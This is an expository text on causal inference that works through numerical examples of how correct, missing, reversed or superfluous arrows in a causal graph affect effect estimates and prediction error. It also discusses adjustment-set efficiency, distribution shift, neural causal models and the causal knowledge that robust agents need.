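Here and in the examples below, all causes and noise terms are independent with variance 1. Raising D by 1 raises Y by 1. An analyst who ignores L and regresses Y on D alone gets a slope of

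cov(D, Y) / var(D) = 4/2 = 2.

The surplus of 1 is the effect of L on Y (2) times the average rise in L per unit of D (1/2). More data do not remove it. They only shrink the standard error, from 0.12 with 100 patients to 0.012 with 10,000, so the analyst becomes more certain of the wrong answer. Adjusting for L gives the correct effect of 1, with a standard error of 0.10 for 100 patients.

If the data include L, the error depends on which of its two arrows is missing and on the method. If the graph omits only L → D, a masked network still predicts Y from both D and L and estimates the effect correctly, but a method that adjusts for the parents of the treatment has nothing to adjust for and estimates 2. If the graph omits only L → Y, the masked network estimates 2 and parent adjustment estimates 1. The data can expose either mistake because each graph implies an independence that does not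 hold, but neither independence can be tested if L was not recorded.

Now suppose that Z affects the dose but has no effect of its own on the outcome:

D = Z + noise

Y = D + noise

A superfluous arrow from Z to Y leads the analyst to adjust for Z. The estimated effect of D is still right on average, because the fitted weight on Z averages zero. But the regression can use only the half of the variance in D that Z doesn't explain, so the variance of the estimate doubles from 1/(2n) to 1/n. At n = 100, the standard error rises from 0.07 to 0.10, and it would take twice as many patients to restore the original precision. If Z explained 90% of the variance in D instead of half, adjusting for it would multiply the variance of the estimate by ten.

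### Counting the wrong answers

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, quantify this asymmetry. SID counts the ordered pairs of variables for which using a graph can lead to a wrong answer about how setting the first variable affects the second. It assumes unlimited data and an analyst who adjusts for the first variable's parents in that graph.

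Their example has five variables and so 20 ordered pairs. X₁ causes X₂, and both cause Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The middle row of the table follows from the same rule but is not in their example.

| Single error in the graph | Wrong answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Extra arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ | 0 |
| Missing arrow from X₁ to X₂ | 4 |
| Reversed arrow between X₁ and X₂ | 8 |

The usual score for a graph counts incorrect links, so it would be the same for all three. With the arrow missing, the analyst no longer adjusts for X₁ when estimating the effect of X₂ on the three Y variables, and mistakes the correlation between X₂ and X₁ for an effect of X₂. Reversing the arrow causes further errors, because the analyst now adjusts for X₂ when estimating the effects of X₁, although X₂ carries part of those effects. One wrong link among five variables can cause at most eight errors.

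A reversed link can do the same harm as a missing one. If the analyst in the dose example draws D → L instead of L → D, L looks like a step between dose and outcome. The estimated effect is then again 2, of which 1 is direct and 2 × 1/2 = 1 passes through L.

Peters and Bühlmann prove that a graph produces no errors of this kind exactly when it contains every true arrow, however many others it has. A graph that joins ten unrelated variables with 45 superfluous arrows would still give correct answers. The theorem allows a pair to be wrong under some distributions and right under others, but in 20,000 simulated linear systems the distance always equalled the number of wrong effects. The theorem does not cover precision, and it assumes that there are no hidden variables.

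### When adjusting for more does harm

The advice to include doubtful arrows does not extend to adjusting for every available variable. If an extra arrow respects the causal order, a mediator (a step between treatment and outcome) remains a mediator, so the analyst still knows not to hold it fixed. Somebody who puts all the columns into a regression also adjusts for any mediators among them. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) work out what adjusting for a variable would do at each of its possible positions in the graph.

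In the running example, exposure C affects the questionnaire score S only through the disease Y, and its total effect is 1. Adjusting for Y gives an estimate of 0, because exposure makes no difference to the score among people who are equally ill. Adjusting for a noisy measurement of Y removes only part of the effect, and if the noise has variance 1, the estimate is halved.

Adjusting for an effect of the outcome is also a mistake. The best predictor of Y from exposure C and score S is (C + S)/2, so reading the weight on C as a causal effect would give 0.5 instead of the correct value of 1. But Cinelli and colleagues note that the adjusted estimate would still be zero if exposure had no effect, so the regression can still test whether there is any effect.

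The textbook example of a bad control is a collider, a common effect of treatment and outcome. For example, if D is the dose a patient receives and Y is the severity of illness, with Y = D + noise, both might lengthen the hospital stay, so that length of stay = D + Y + noise. The true effect of D on Y is 1, but adjusting for length of stay reduces the estimate to 0. If the treatment had no effect, the same adjustment would give an estimate of −0.5, because among patients who stayed equally long, those on a higher dose tend to be less ill; otherwise they would have stayed longer.

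One might hope to avoid all this by adjusting only for what happened before the treatment. That is safe if there are no hidden confounders, but hidden variables can make even an early measurement harmful. Suppose anxious people take higher doses and visit doctors more often, while frail people also visit doctors more often and become more severely ill:

D = anxiety + noise

earlier visits = anxiety + frailty + noise

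Y = D + frailty + noise

The data do not include anxiety or frailty. A regression of Y on D alone gives the correct effect of 1, because frailty does not influence the dose. Adjusting for earlier visits lowers the estimate to 0.8, because among people with the same number of visits, the anxious ones tend to be less frail. If the data did include anxiety, adjusting for it as well would bring the estimate back to 1. Whether a variable is a bad control therefore depends on which other variables are in the adjustment set.

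Adjusting for the superfluous variable Z can increase bias as well as waste data. Suppose the earlier example also has a hidden confounder U, so that D = Z + U + noise and Y = D + U + noise. The estimated effect is 1.33 without adjustment and 1.5 after adjusting for Z. Adjustment removes the harmless variation in dose that came from Z, so U accounts for a larger share of what remains. Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

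These problems matter for methods that choose their own controls. Double machine learning uses flexible models to predict both treatment and outcome from the other variables, and estimates the effect from what those predictions leave unexplained. In the simulations of *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021), double machine learning beat a simpler automatic method only when the candidate controls were not affected by the treatment, the outcome, or hidden causes of either. The paper warns that as the number of columns grows, including a bad control becomes more likely and thinking about each column becomes harder. *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) adds that researchers cannot use data to test directly whether a variable is a good control, so they have to argue for it from what they know about the subject.

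### Why prediction error cannot choose the graph

Trying several graphs and keeping the one whose model predicts best on held-out data can select the wrong graph. The table applies this test to the examples above. The true effect is 1 in every row, and the prediction error is the mean squared error with unlimited data.

| Variable added to the regression | Estimated effect | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
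| Common cause L | 2 → 1 | 3 → 1 |
| Superfluous Z | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Superfluous Z, with a hidden confounder | 1.33 → 1.5 | 1.67 → 1.5 |
| Earlier visits | 1 → 0.8 | 2 → 1.6 |
| Mediator (disease, for the effect of exposure on score) | 1 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Effect of the outcome (score, for the effect of exposure on disease) | 1 → 0.5 | 1 → 0.5 |
| Common effect (length of stay) | 1 → 0 | 1 → 0.5 |

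The added variable reduces the prediction error in six of the seven rows but improves the estimate in only one. Any variable that carries information about the outcome can reduce prediction error, whether it is a cause, an effect or only a correlate.

Vowels and colleagues ran into this in a simulation of the Causal Transformer, their network that uses a graph to mask attention. The data contain a treatment D, a mediator L₁, an outcome Y and a common effect L₂ of treatment and outcome. The supplement gives the equations as

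L₁ = 0.8D + noise

Y = 0.8D + 0.4L₁ + noise

L₂ = 0.7Y + 0.6D + noise,

so the total effect of D on Y is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.12. Each of 30 runs used 10,000 samples, with a fifth held out to measure the prediction error. The network received either the true graph or one of two wrong ones.

| Graph supplied | Error in the estimated effect | Prediction error for Y |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.058 | 1.004 |
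| Wrong graph that treats the other variables as ordinary predictors of Y | 2.314 | about 0.56 |
| Wrong graph with one missing and one reversed arrow | 1.382 | about 0.56 |

The true graph gives by far the best estimate of the effect but the worst predictions. The paper's main text says that the true graph also has the lowest prediction error, which contradicts the paper's own table. The supplement describes the result correctly, and reports that the wrong graphs predict about as well as a random forest and other models with no graph.

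As with the questionnaire in the running example, a wrong graph can predict better than the correct one because it lets the network use L₂, an effect of Y that contains information about the noise in Y.

The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Under the printed equations, even an ideal predictor that used every variable would have an error of 1/(1 + 0.7²) = 0.67, so the table must come from somewhat different coefficients. The two goals still conflict under the printed equations, because the best predictor gives D a weight of only 0.26, far from the true effect of 1.12.

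Vowels and colleagues also suggest that even an incorrect graph may give more meaningful results than no graph. The second wrong graph did produce a smaller error than the first, but if the true effect was 1.12, always estimating zero effect would have produced a smaller error than either.

Testing how well a graph predicts all the variables is better than testing only how well it predicts the outcome, but it still cannot distinguish Markov equivalent graphs, which may imply different effects for every intervention. Peters and Bühlmann give the example of a chain in which each variable causes the next. The reversed chain is Markov equivalent, but with ten variables, all 90 intervention effects inferred from it are wrong.

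### How a correct graph makes estimates more precise

So far the graph has served to avoid bias. Often, though, several sets of variables would all remove the confounding, and a correct graph can then show which one gives the most precise estimate. Henckel, Perković and Maathuis (2019), in *Graphical criteria for efficient total effect estimation via adjustment*, start from a formula for linear systems. In large samples, the variance of the estimated effect of D on Y is

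Var(Y | D, adjusted variables) / (n · Var(D | adjusted variables)).

A good set of controls explains as much of the outcome as possible and as little of the treatment. Suppose D = Z + noise as before, and the outcome has a second cause R, unrelated to the treatment, so that Y = D + R + noise. The estimate is unbiased without any adjustment, but the choice of controls affects its precision.

| Adjusted for | Variance left in Y | Variance left in D | Standard error at n = 100 |
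|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Z and R | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |

Henckel and colleagues prove both patterns in general. In large samples, neither dropping an unnecessary parent of the treatment nor adding a parent of the outcome makes the estimate less precise, provided the adjustment set still removes all the confounding. In a randomised trial the treatment has no parents, so adjusting for more variables measured beforehand cannot reduce precision in large samples. The second and third rows of the table would keep their order whatever the coefficients. The first and last rows are equal only because of the numbers chosen here, and the graph alone cannot rank them.

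It is therefore surprising that the graph alone always identifies the best set, at least if the data include all the variables. The recipe has three steps:

1. Find every variable on a directed path from the treatment to the outcome, including the outcome itself.
2. List the parents of these variables.
3. Remove the treatment, the variables from step 1 and all their descendants.

This leaves R in the example and L in the earlier one with a common cause. When there is a mediator, the set also includes the mediator's other causes, which help explain the outcome without blocking the effect.

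Analysts often adjust for the parents of the treatment instead. This removes confounding but tends to increase the variance of the estimate, since the parents usually explain much of the variation in the treatment. Henckel and colleagues drew six sets of random coefficients for one small graph, and adjusting for the parents gave 1.5 to 5.7 times the variance of using the best adjustment set. They then simulated 10,000 larger systems of 10 to 100 variables. The best adjustment set gave, on average, less than half the squared error of either adjusting for the parents or not adjusting.

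The recommended set's advantage shrank but did not vanish when an algorithm had to estimate the graph from the data. For single treatments, the set's error was more than 1.5 times that of a given alternative in at most 0.2% of cases with the true graph, but in up to 7.1% with an estimated one.

The gains were modest under each of three proposed graphs for measurements of 11 proteins and related molecules in human immune cells. Henckel and colleagues attribute this to the graphs being small and sparse, so that the best set and the parents often overlapped. Because the true effects are unknown, they could compare only the estimated variances, not how close the estimates were to the truth.

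The result also holds for nonlinear mechanisms, which matters because neural networks are rarely restricted to linear ones. Rotnitzky and Smucler (2019), in *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation*, prove that the same set is best when the mechanisms can have any form and the analyst estimates them flexibly, for instance with double machine learning. The guarantee does not extend to a series of treatments in which doctors adapt later doses to the results of earlier ones. For some graphs of such treatments, the best controls depend on the unknown mechanisms.

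Hidden variables cause the same difficulty for a single treatment. In one of Henckel and colleagues' examples, the best control is missing from the data, and the analyst must choose between adjusting for two other variables and adjusting for nothing. Neither choice introduces bias. Compared with adjusting for nothing, adjusting for the two variables lowers the variance from 0.97 to 0.75 with one set of coefficients but raises it from 0.50 to 0.56 with another.

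Rotnitzky and Smucler show that if an effect can be calculated from the treatment, the outcome and the mediators between them, adjustment alone is never fully efficient, even with the best set of controls. This is why, in the chain of ten variables discussed earlier, multiplying the nine estimated slopes was more precise than regressing the last variable directly on the first. Multiplying the slopes gains precision by assuming that the arrows missing from the graph do not exist, so the estimate is biased if one of them does.

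## How much data decides whether graph knowledge pays

Leaving an arrow out of a graph makes an estimate more precise, but biases it if the arrow exists. The sample size determines which effect is larger. Suppose the dose D and the outcome Y again have a common cause L, but L now has only a weak effect on Y:

D = L + noise

Y = D + 0.1L + noise

Ignoring L biases the estimated effect of the dose by 0.05. With 100 patients, this bias hardly matters. The typical error is 0.09 without adjustment and 0.10 with it, because adjusting for L leaves only half the variation in dose to estimate from. With 10,000 patients, the typical error is 0.05 without adjustment and 0.01 with it.

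*Probably approximately correct high-dimensional causal effect estimation given a valid adjustment set* (2024) proves a bound of this kind for discrete variables. The total error is at most the bias from choosing the wrong controls plus the error from limited data, so a small set of controls that misses some confounding can give a more accurate estimate than a larger set that removes all of it. The error from limited data grows especially fast with the number of controls when they are discrete, since ten yes-or-no controls split the patients into 1,024 groups.

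### Approximation and estimation error

Prediction error splits in a similar way. Approximation error is the loss a constraint causes even with unlimited data, by preventing the model from expressing the best predictor. Estimation error is the further loss from fitting the model to a limited sample. A constraint never reduces approximation error, but it usually reduces estimation error. Adding data reduces only estimation error.

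For a linear regression with k coefficients and Gaussian variables, the expected squared error on new cases is

σ²(1 + k/(n − k − 1)),

where n is the sample size and σ² is the error that would remain with unlimited data. The table applies this formula to 20 features and a noise variance of 1. A correct graph keeps the four features that matter. A wrong graph also keeps four, but omits a fifth that contributes 0.1 to the variance of the outcome.

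| Samples | All 20 features | Correct graph | Graph that omits a weak cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.22 | 1.16 | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| 181 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

With up to 180 samples, even the wrong graph is better than none. Beyond that, its approximation error of 0.1 outweighs the reduction in estimation error. The correct graph never hurts here, but its advantage shrinks with more data, as it did in the simulations of Scherrer and colleagues.

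### What a correct graph saves

*Data Augmentation via Causal-Residual Bootstrapping* (Gajewski, Xiao and Mazaheri, 2026) proves that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, imposing a correct graph lowers the expected prediction error by about C/n, where n is the sample size and C is a constant that depends on the graph and the distribution.

C can be very small. In the running example, both exposure and questionnaire score help predict disease severity, so the graph removes neither and only rules out a direct link between them. The algebra gives C = 1/8, and the estimation error without the graph is 1/n. With 100 patients, the graph therefore lowers an error of about 0.51 by roughly 0.001.

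Knowledge about many parts of a graph does not reduce the data a model needs. Gajewski and colleagues show that a constraint improves the prediction of Y only if it involves the Markov boundary of Y, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Which links are known also matters for estimating treatment effects. In *Knowledge-Informed Local Causal Discovery of Optimal Adjustment Sets* (2026), knowledge about links near the target steadily reduced the error in estimated effects, whereas knowledge about randomly chosen links sometimes improved the graph but made the estimate worse. The gains were largest when data were scarce and the causal structure was complex.

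To use a graph with any kind of predictor, Gajewski and colleagues turn it into extra training data:

1. Fit a model that predicts each variable from its parents, and keep the prediction errors.
2. Draw new values for the variables without parents from the recorded ones.
3. Generate the other variables in causal order, adding a randomly chosen recorded error to each prediction.

They tested this on the Causal Chamber, a laboratory apparatus of lights, polarisers and sensors whose construction determines the causal graph. With 100 samples, the extra data reduced the average error of boosted trees. The largest improvement for any variable was 0.227, and the largest deterioration was 0.006. The benefit shrank as the sample grew.

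An older augmentation method that also received the graph did worse than no augmentation at every sample size. It must estimate probability densities, which is hard with little data. *A Guide for Practical Use of ADMG Causal Data Augmentation* (2023) found that this method needs a minimum number of observations to improve accuracy, which small datasets may not have. A graph may therefore be most useful at sample sizes that are too small for some methods to benefit from it.

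Bouabid, Fawkes and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Returning The Favour*, impose a constraint without discarding any feature. Suppose rain and a randomly timed sprinkler both wet the pavement. The sprinkler helps to explain a wet pavement, but it is independent of rain. The average prediction of rain should therefore be the same whether the sprinkler is on or off. If a fitted model violates this, one can estimate the discrepancy and subtract it. Estimating it requires no record of rain, so unlabelled data help.

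The gain again shrinks in proportion to 1/n. On simulated climate data with 50 labelled and 200 unlabelled cases, the correction lowered the squared error from 0.88 to 0.86 for a kernel regression and from 0.90 to 0.89 for a random forest. Bouabid and colleagues warn that a partly wrong graph would probably make predictions worse, but that a graph implying nearly the right independences might still help in small samples.

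### Two candidate sets for skin cancer

All these results concern a single distribution. Under distribution shift, an analyst may have plenty of labelled data from old environments but little from the new one. Kostin and colleagues work out when causal knowledge helps linear regression in this situation.

The skin-cancer example has two causes, GP and SE, and two symptoms, MC and MT. The analyst knows that the mechanism of MC differs between the old and new populations, but not whether the mechanism of MT does too. The causes have a stable relation to the disease either way, but MT is safe to use only if its mechanism is the same in both populations. The analyst therefore has two candidate feature sets, {GP, SE} and {GP, SE, MT}.

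More uncertainty lengthens the list, since each possible combination of graph and shifting mechanisms may add a set. Hidden confounders can also lengthen it. Even when the analyst knows the graph and which mechanisms shift, up to 2^(d/4) sets may remain for d features, or up to 32 sets for 20 features.

The analyst trains one predictor per set on the old data and uses the new data to choose among them. Picking the candidate with the smallest error on the new samples is the obvious method, but it gives a weak guarantee. With M candidates and n new samples, the chosen predictor's error may exceed the best candidate's by about √(log M / n), using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. For 8 candidates and 100 samples, that is 0.14.

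Kostin and colleagues propose a procedure with a better guarantee. It splits the new data into two halves.

1. Train a model on the first half alone. Keep the candidates whose predictions are close enough to this model's, within a margin proportional to d/n. If none remain, use the model trained on the new data.
2. On the second half, form a weighted average of the remaining candidates. Discard any that lie further from the average than a margin proportional to log M / n, and repeat until the list stops changing.

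The first step protects against the case where every candidate on the list is bad. The averaging in the second step improves on the obvious method. If two candidates are equally accurate but make different predictions, their average has a smaller squared error than either, so the procedure does not have to choose one too early.

### How large the gap must be

Call the difference between a predictor's error in the new environment and that of the best linear predictor there its excess error. Let ε be the excess error of the best candidate, and let the gap Δ be how much worse another candidate is. Kostin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their procedure has an excess error of at most

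min{ K · d/n, ε + Δ_max + 3r(N) },

where K is a constant and N is the number of old samples. The first term is what an analyst could achieve with the new data alone. In the second, r(N) is the error from having limited old data, and Δ_max is the largest gap too small for the procedure to detect. Such a gap is at most a constant times ε + log M / n + r(N).

If ε and r(N) are small enough, the procedure therefore matches the best candidate once every gap exceeds roughly

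log M / n.

With 8 candidates and 100 new samples, this is 2.08/100, or about 0.02. If several candidates are almost equally good, only the gap between them and the bad ones needs to be this large.

A matching negative result holds for gaps that are too small, even with unlimited old data. Kostin and colleagues construct two possible new environments that are hard to tell apart, where the better candidate in one is the worse candidate in the other. If the gap is below 1/(16n), any rule for picking a candidate picks the worse one at least 7/16 of the time in one of the environments, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. If the gap is below 3/(28n), even an algorithm that may mix the candidates or ignore them has an excess error of at least Δ/8 with a probability of at least 3/8 in one of the environments.

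In both results, the necessary gap shrinks as 1/n, but the negative result covers only lists of two candidates. It is an open question whether a longer list requires a larger gap, as the factor log M suggests.

An undetectable gap also adds little error. If ε and r(N) are small, the procedure's excess error is at most of the order of log M / n. With 8 candidates, 20 features and 100 new samples, this is 0.02, compared with d/n = 0.2 for the new data alone. A short list can therefore be useful even when we can't tell which candidate is best. If the list contains every possible set of features, log M is 0.69d and most of this advantage disappears.

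A list of candidates helps most when one candidate is very accurate and the gaps are large. With d = 20 features, a model trained only on new data needs about d/0.01 = 2,000 samples to reach an excess error of 0.01. With a suitable list of 8 candidates, about d = 20 samples are enough if the gaps exceed roughly 0.1. The full theorem requires slightly more new samples, on the order of d · log d, which is about 60 here.

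The old data must meet conditions as well. For large N,

r(N) ≈ 2√(ε_worst · λ · (d + log M) / N),

again up to constants, where ε_worst is the excess error of the worst candidate. The factor λ measures the shift in the features. It is the largest ratio, over all weighted sums of the features, between the mean square in the new environment and that in the old. If ε_worst and λ are both 1, keeping r(N) below 0.02 in the example with 8 candidates and 20 features takes about 200,000 old samples. If λ is 4, it takes four times as many. The new samples that causal knowledge saves may therefore depend on a very large supply of old ones.

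### Why large shifts make the choice easier

In Kostin and colleagues' linear version of the skin-cancer example, the disease is the sum of its two causes plus noise, and each symptom is the disease plus noise. All causes and noise terms have variance 1. In the new population, MC and both causes shift by t, but the mechanism of MT stays the same. The table shows the squared error of three predictors trained on unlimited old data.

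| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and MT | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.11 |
| Gap between the last two predictors | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 2.61 |

The error of the all-feature predictor is 1/3 + t²/9, so it is the most accurate until t reaches √1.5 (about 1.22). Near that point, it is hard to tell apart from the predictor that uses the causes and MT, but the choice also makes little difference. At t = 1, their errors differ by 1/18, so distinguishing them takes about 18 new samples, up to constants. At t = 2, about 4 are enough, and at t = 5 the difference in error no longer limits the procedure.

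This pattern holds for nearly all linear systems without hidden confounders in which the shift adds an offset to some of the features. A predictor with a stable set of features keeps its old error, while the error of any other predictor grows in proportion to t². The number of new samples needed therefore falls as log M / t², down to the minimum that the theorem always requires. However, Kostin and colleagues derive this for unlimited old data. With limited old data, a larger shift also raises ε_worst and λ, which increases the error r(N).

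Large shifts widen the gap between stable and unstable predictors, but not the gap between two stable ones. Using MT as well as the causes lowers the error from 1 to 0.5 for every value of t.

A simulation of the same system shows how much the causal knowledge itself contributes. Kostin and colleagues ran their procedure with three lists:

- Two candidates, from an analyst who knows the graph and which mechanisms shift. They are the causes with MT, and all four features.
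- Eight candidates, from an analyst who only has data from two old populations that differ in one cause. These are all the sets that include that cause.
- All 16 sets of features, from an analyst with no causal knowledge.

With small shifts, the three lists gave nearly the same error because the procedure settled on the all-feature predictor each time. With large shifts, it settled on the causes and MT for all three lists. The lists differed mainly at medium shifts, where the procedure could not reliably discard the bad candidates with 4 new samples, and longer lists tended to produce larger errors. With 8 samples, the differences were much smaller.

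Large shifts thus increase the advantage of a list of candidates over a single model trained on the old data, but they don't increase the advantage of using the graph over listing every set, because a few labelled samples can then replace the graph.

The stable predictor also loses its advantage once there are enough new data. In the skin-cancer example, its excess error stays at 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 however many samples the analyst collects. Fewer than 20 patients from the new population would be enough to train a model from scratch with a smaller error on average. In general, the list of candidates helps when n is above roughly log M / Δ and below roughly d/ε. With M = 8 candidates, d = 20 features, a gap of Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that range is about 20 to 2,000 new samples. The lower limit rises to about 60 if one includes the theorem's minimum.

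Knowing the graph does not always shorten the list. Suppose a disease has 20 symptoms, and the analyst knows that any of their mechanisms may shift but not by how much. Any of the 2²⁰ sets of symptoms (over a million) could be the best, depending on which symptoms actually shift. Kostin and colleagues prove that a list guaranteed to include the best set must contain all of them. Even with only one shifting symptom, the list may need more than half a million sets if the other 19 features are all causes of the disease.

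### Tests on light, images, genes and patients

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on three real datasets.

| Data | Old environments | Candidates | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light sensors in the Causal Chamber | 3, with 10,000 samples each | Sets of features that passed a test of invariance | 50 |
| Images from inside the same apparatus | 3 | 21 | 5 |
| Activity of 10 genes in human cells | 4 | 512 | 20 |

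On the sensor data, the model trained on all the old data had the largest error in the new environment, followed by anchor regression and then a model restricted to the features common to every accepted set. The procedure achieved a low error with few new samples, and with more it also did better than picking the candidate with the smallest error.

The image task was to predict the brightness of the lights. The candidate models came from applying three training methods to each of the seven combinations of old environments, using image features from a pretrained network. Ordinary training, invariant risk minimization and Group DRO on all the old data gave very similar models with large errors. As the sample grew, only the new procedure moved successfully from the best candidate to a model trained on the new data. Picking the candidate with the smallest error sometimes did worse than using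 the new data alone.

In the gene experiment, the task was to predict the activity of one gene from nine others, with 5 to 60 labelled cells from the new environment. The invariance test accepted no set of features, probably because many unobserved genes influence the observed ones, so all 2⁹ = 512 sets remained candidates. With 60 cells, the gap required by the formula above is about log 512 / 60 = 0.10. That is not much less than d/n = 0.15, so the list of candidates can add little to what the new data provide alone unless some gaps are large.

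The researchers did not give the procedure a causal graph in any of the three experiments, although the graph of the light apparatus is known. The experiments therefore test how well the procedure can choose among candidates using a few labelled samples, and provide little evidence of how much a graph would have helped. They also depart from the theory in two ways. The procedure's two margins depend on constants that the researchers estimated from the data without ensuring that the estimates met the theorem's requirements. The averaging method they used achieves the fast rate only on average, whereas the theorem requires it with high probability.

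Hospital data give a more practical measure of what old data are worth. Londschien and colleagues asked how many patients it takes to match a model trained elsewhere, using only patients from the new hospital. They distinguish three stages as the number of new patients grows. With very few, the outside model works best unchanged. With more, it works best when adjusted to the new patients, for instance by keeping the structure of its decision trees and re-estimating the values they predict. With many, a model trained only on the new patients works best.

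At a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients predicted kidney function as well as one trained on about 300,000 patients from six other databases. For several of the other targets, training the outside model with anchor regression roughly doubled the number of local patients needed to match it. That is a considerable gain given how little the method lowered the squared error, but it again assumes the best penalty setting.

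## Learning the structure instead of supplying it

With enough labelled data from a new hospital, a model can predict well there without a causal graph. When the aim is to predict the effects of interventions, whether a network can learn the causal structure instead of being given it depends more on the kind of data it receives than on its size.

### What a flexible network can represent

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) study a model with one neural network for each variable. Each network computes its variable from the variable's parents and random noise between 0 and 1. Two networks that share a noise input behave as if a hidden confounder influenced both variables. Replacing a variable's network with a constant simulates an intervention on that variable.

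Xia and colleagues call this a neural causal model. They prove that for every structural causal model whose variables take finitely many values, some neural causal model produces the same observational data, intervention results and counterfactuals. So when a network fails to learn causes, the reason is not a lack of expressive power.

The same result explains why a good fit is not enough. A family that contains every structural causal model also contains models that match on all observational data but differ on interventions, as the Markov equivalent versions of the running example do. Xia and colleagues prove that a perfect fit to observational data would determine the effect of every intervention only for a set of structural causal models of measure zero, so for almost all models, adding layers or patients does not make those effects identifiable.

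### What the graph restores

A graph narrows the family of models because each network receives only its variable's parents, and two networks share a random number only where the graph allows a hidden confounder. If the graph is correct, the narrower family still contains a model that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention. An intervention's effect is identifiable if every model in this family that fits the observational data predicts the same effect.

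The treatment effect in the earlier example of surgery and medication is identifiable when the data include age. Every model that follows the graph and fits the data gives the correct effect of 10 percentage points. A network without the graph fits the data just as well, but an analyst who estimates the effect by comparing its predictions for treated and untreated patients gets 34 points.

If nobody recorded age, the graph has to show it as a hidden confounder of treatment and recovery. Half the patients had surgery, and 82% of them recovered. The other half took medication, and 48% of them recovered. One model that fits these figures assumes everybody who took medication would have recovered after surgery, and nobody who had surgery would have recovered on medication. The recovery rate would then be 0.41 + 0.5 = 91% if everyone had surgery and 24% if everyone took medication, so surgery's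 effect would be 67 percentage points. The opposite assumptions fit equally well and give 41% for surgery and 74% for medication, an effect of −33 points. The graph permits both models, so the effect is not identifiable.

An effect can sometimes be identified despite hidden confounding. If smoking causes disease only through tar in the lungs, and the hidden confounder influences smoking and disease but not tar, the effect of smoking on disease is identifiable from data on smoking, tar and disease. An analyst can estimate the effect of smoking on tar, then the effect of tar on disease among people who smoke the same amount, and combine the two.

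Xia and colleagues turn the definition into a test. They train two copies of the constrained model to fit the same data, maximizing the effect in one and minimizing it in the other. If the two effects match, the effect is identifiable and their shared value is the estimate. The test is always right given unlimited data and perfect training.

In simulations with eight small graphs, the gap between the two effects closed slowly in the four identifiable cases and grew quickly in the other four. The identifiable cases were also used to test a network trained without the graph, which treated intervening as the same as conditioning. This network learned the observational distribution but got the average treatment effect right for only one graph, where conditioning and intervening give the same answer. The constrained model was about as accurate as a specialised estimator.

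However, the test assumes that the graph is correct. If the analyst had wrongly left out the hidden confounder between treatment and recovery, both copies would have given the same answer, 34 points.

### What an adaptable agent must know

A single observational dataset is not the only thing a network can learn from. An agent that performs well after many different interventions must somehow have learned what those interventions do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a precise version of this. They measure performance by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible payoff in the same environment. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

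- The agent's decision does not influence the variables that determine its payoff. A diagnosis satisfies this, but a treatment does not.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so some shifts call for a different decision.
- The agent has low regret after any local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, for instance by fixing it or adding a constant. This covers every variable in the environment, including those the agent does not observe, and random mixtures of such interventions.
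- The agent knows which shift has occurred.

For almost all tasks of this kind, an optimal agent's decisions under all these shifts are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the joint distribution of everything that influences the payoff. If the agent has some regret, the reconstructed probabilities are slightly wrong and the weakest arrows may be missing. When the regret is small, the error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can find decisions with low regret.

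An example shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose 80% of people exposed to a substance fall ill, compared with 10% of people who are not exposed. A doctor must guess whether a patient is "ill" or "healthy" without seeing them, and scores 1 for a correct guess. The best guess switches from "healthy" to "ill" once more than half the patients are ill.

| Known intervention | Doctor switches answer at | What the switch implies |
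|---|---|---|
| Make a share r of patients ill and remove the exposure of the rest | r = 44% | 10% of unexposed people fall ill |
| Cure a share r of patients and expose the rest | r = 37.5% | 80% of exposed people fall ill |

In the first row, r + (1 − r) · P(ill | unexposed) equals one half at the switch, which gives the missing probability. If exposure did not cause the disease, the two rows would imply the same probability. If the doctor may have a regret of 0.1, the switch can come at any illness rate between 45% and 55%. An observer might then infer from the first row any illness rate from 0% to 18% among unexposed people, and could not detect a weak effect of exposure.

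The theorem holds whatever the agent's architecture or training. It shows that the agent's decisions must contain the causal knowledge, but this knowledge could have come from a hand-drawn graph, from experiments or from training in many environments. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a designer has to build in a graph.

It does not show that ordinary training will produce the knowledge either. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify. Together with Xia and colleagues' results, this means that an agent trained on a single observational distribution will generally not become robust in this sense, however large it is, unless somebody supplies further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new environment may be enough in some cases. For example, if Y causes X, intervening on Y changes the distribution of X, which would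 not happen if X caused Y.

### How demanding the theorem is

Low regret after every shift is a much higher standard than a small worst-case error. The causal predictor in the running example has the same error however much the questionnaire changes, but its regret is 0.5 if nothing changes. It protects against the worst case without containing any information about how disease affects the questionnaire.

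It also matters whether the agent knows which shift has occurred. If a hospital scores its questionnaire in reverse, the best predictor changes from (C + S)/2 to (C − S)/2, and no single rule is close to optimal in both cases. Richens and Everitt argue that their theorem also covers agents that don't know the shift, since this only makes the task harder. That is correct, but in many settings no such agent may perform well enough for the theorem to apply. For agents that are robust to fewer shifts, Richens and Everitt expect some causal knowledge to be necessary, though less than the complete graph.

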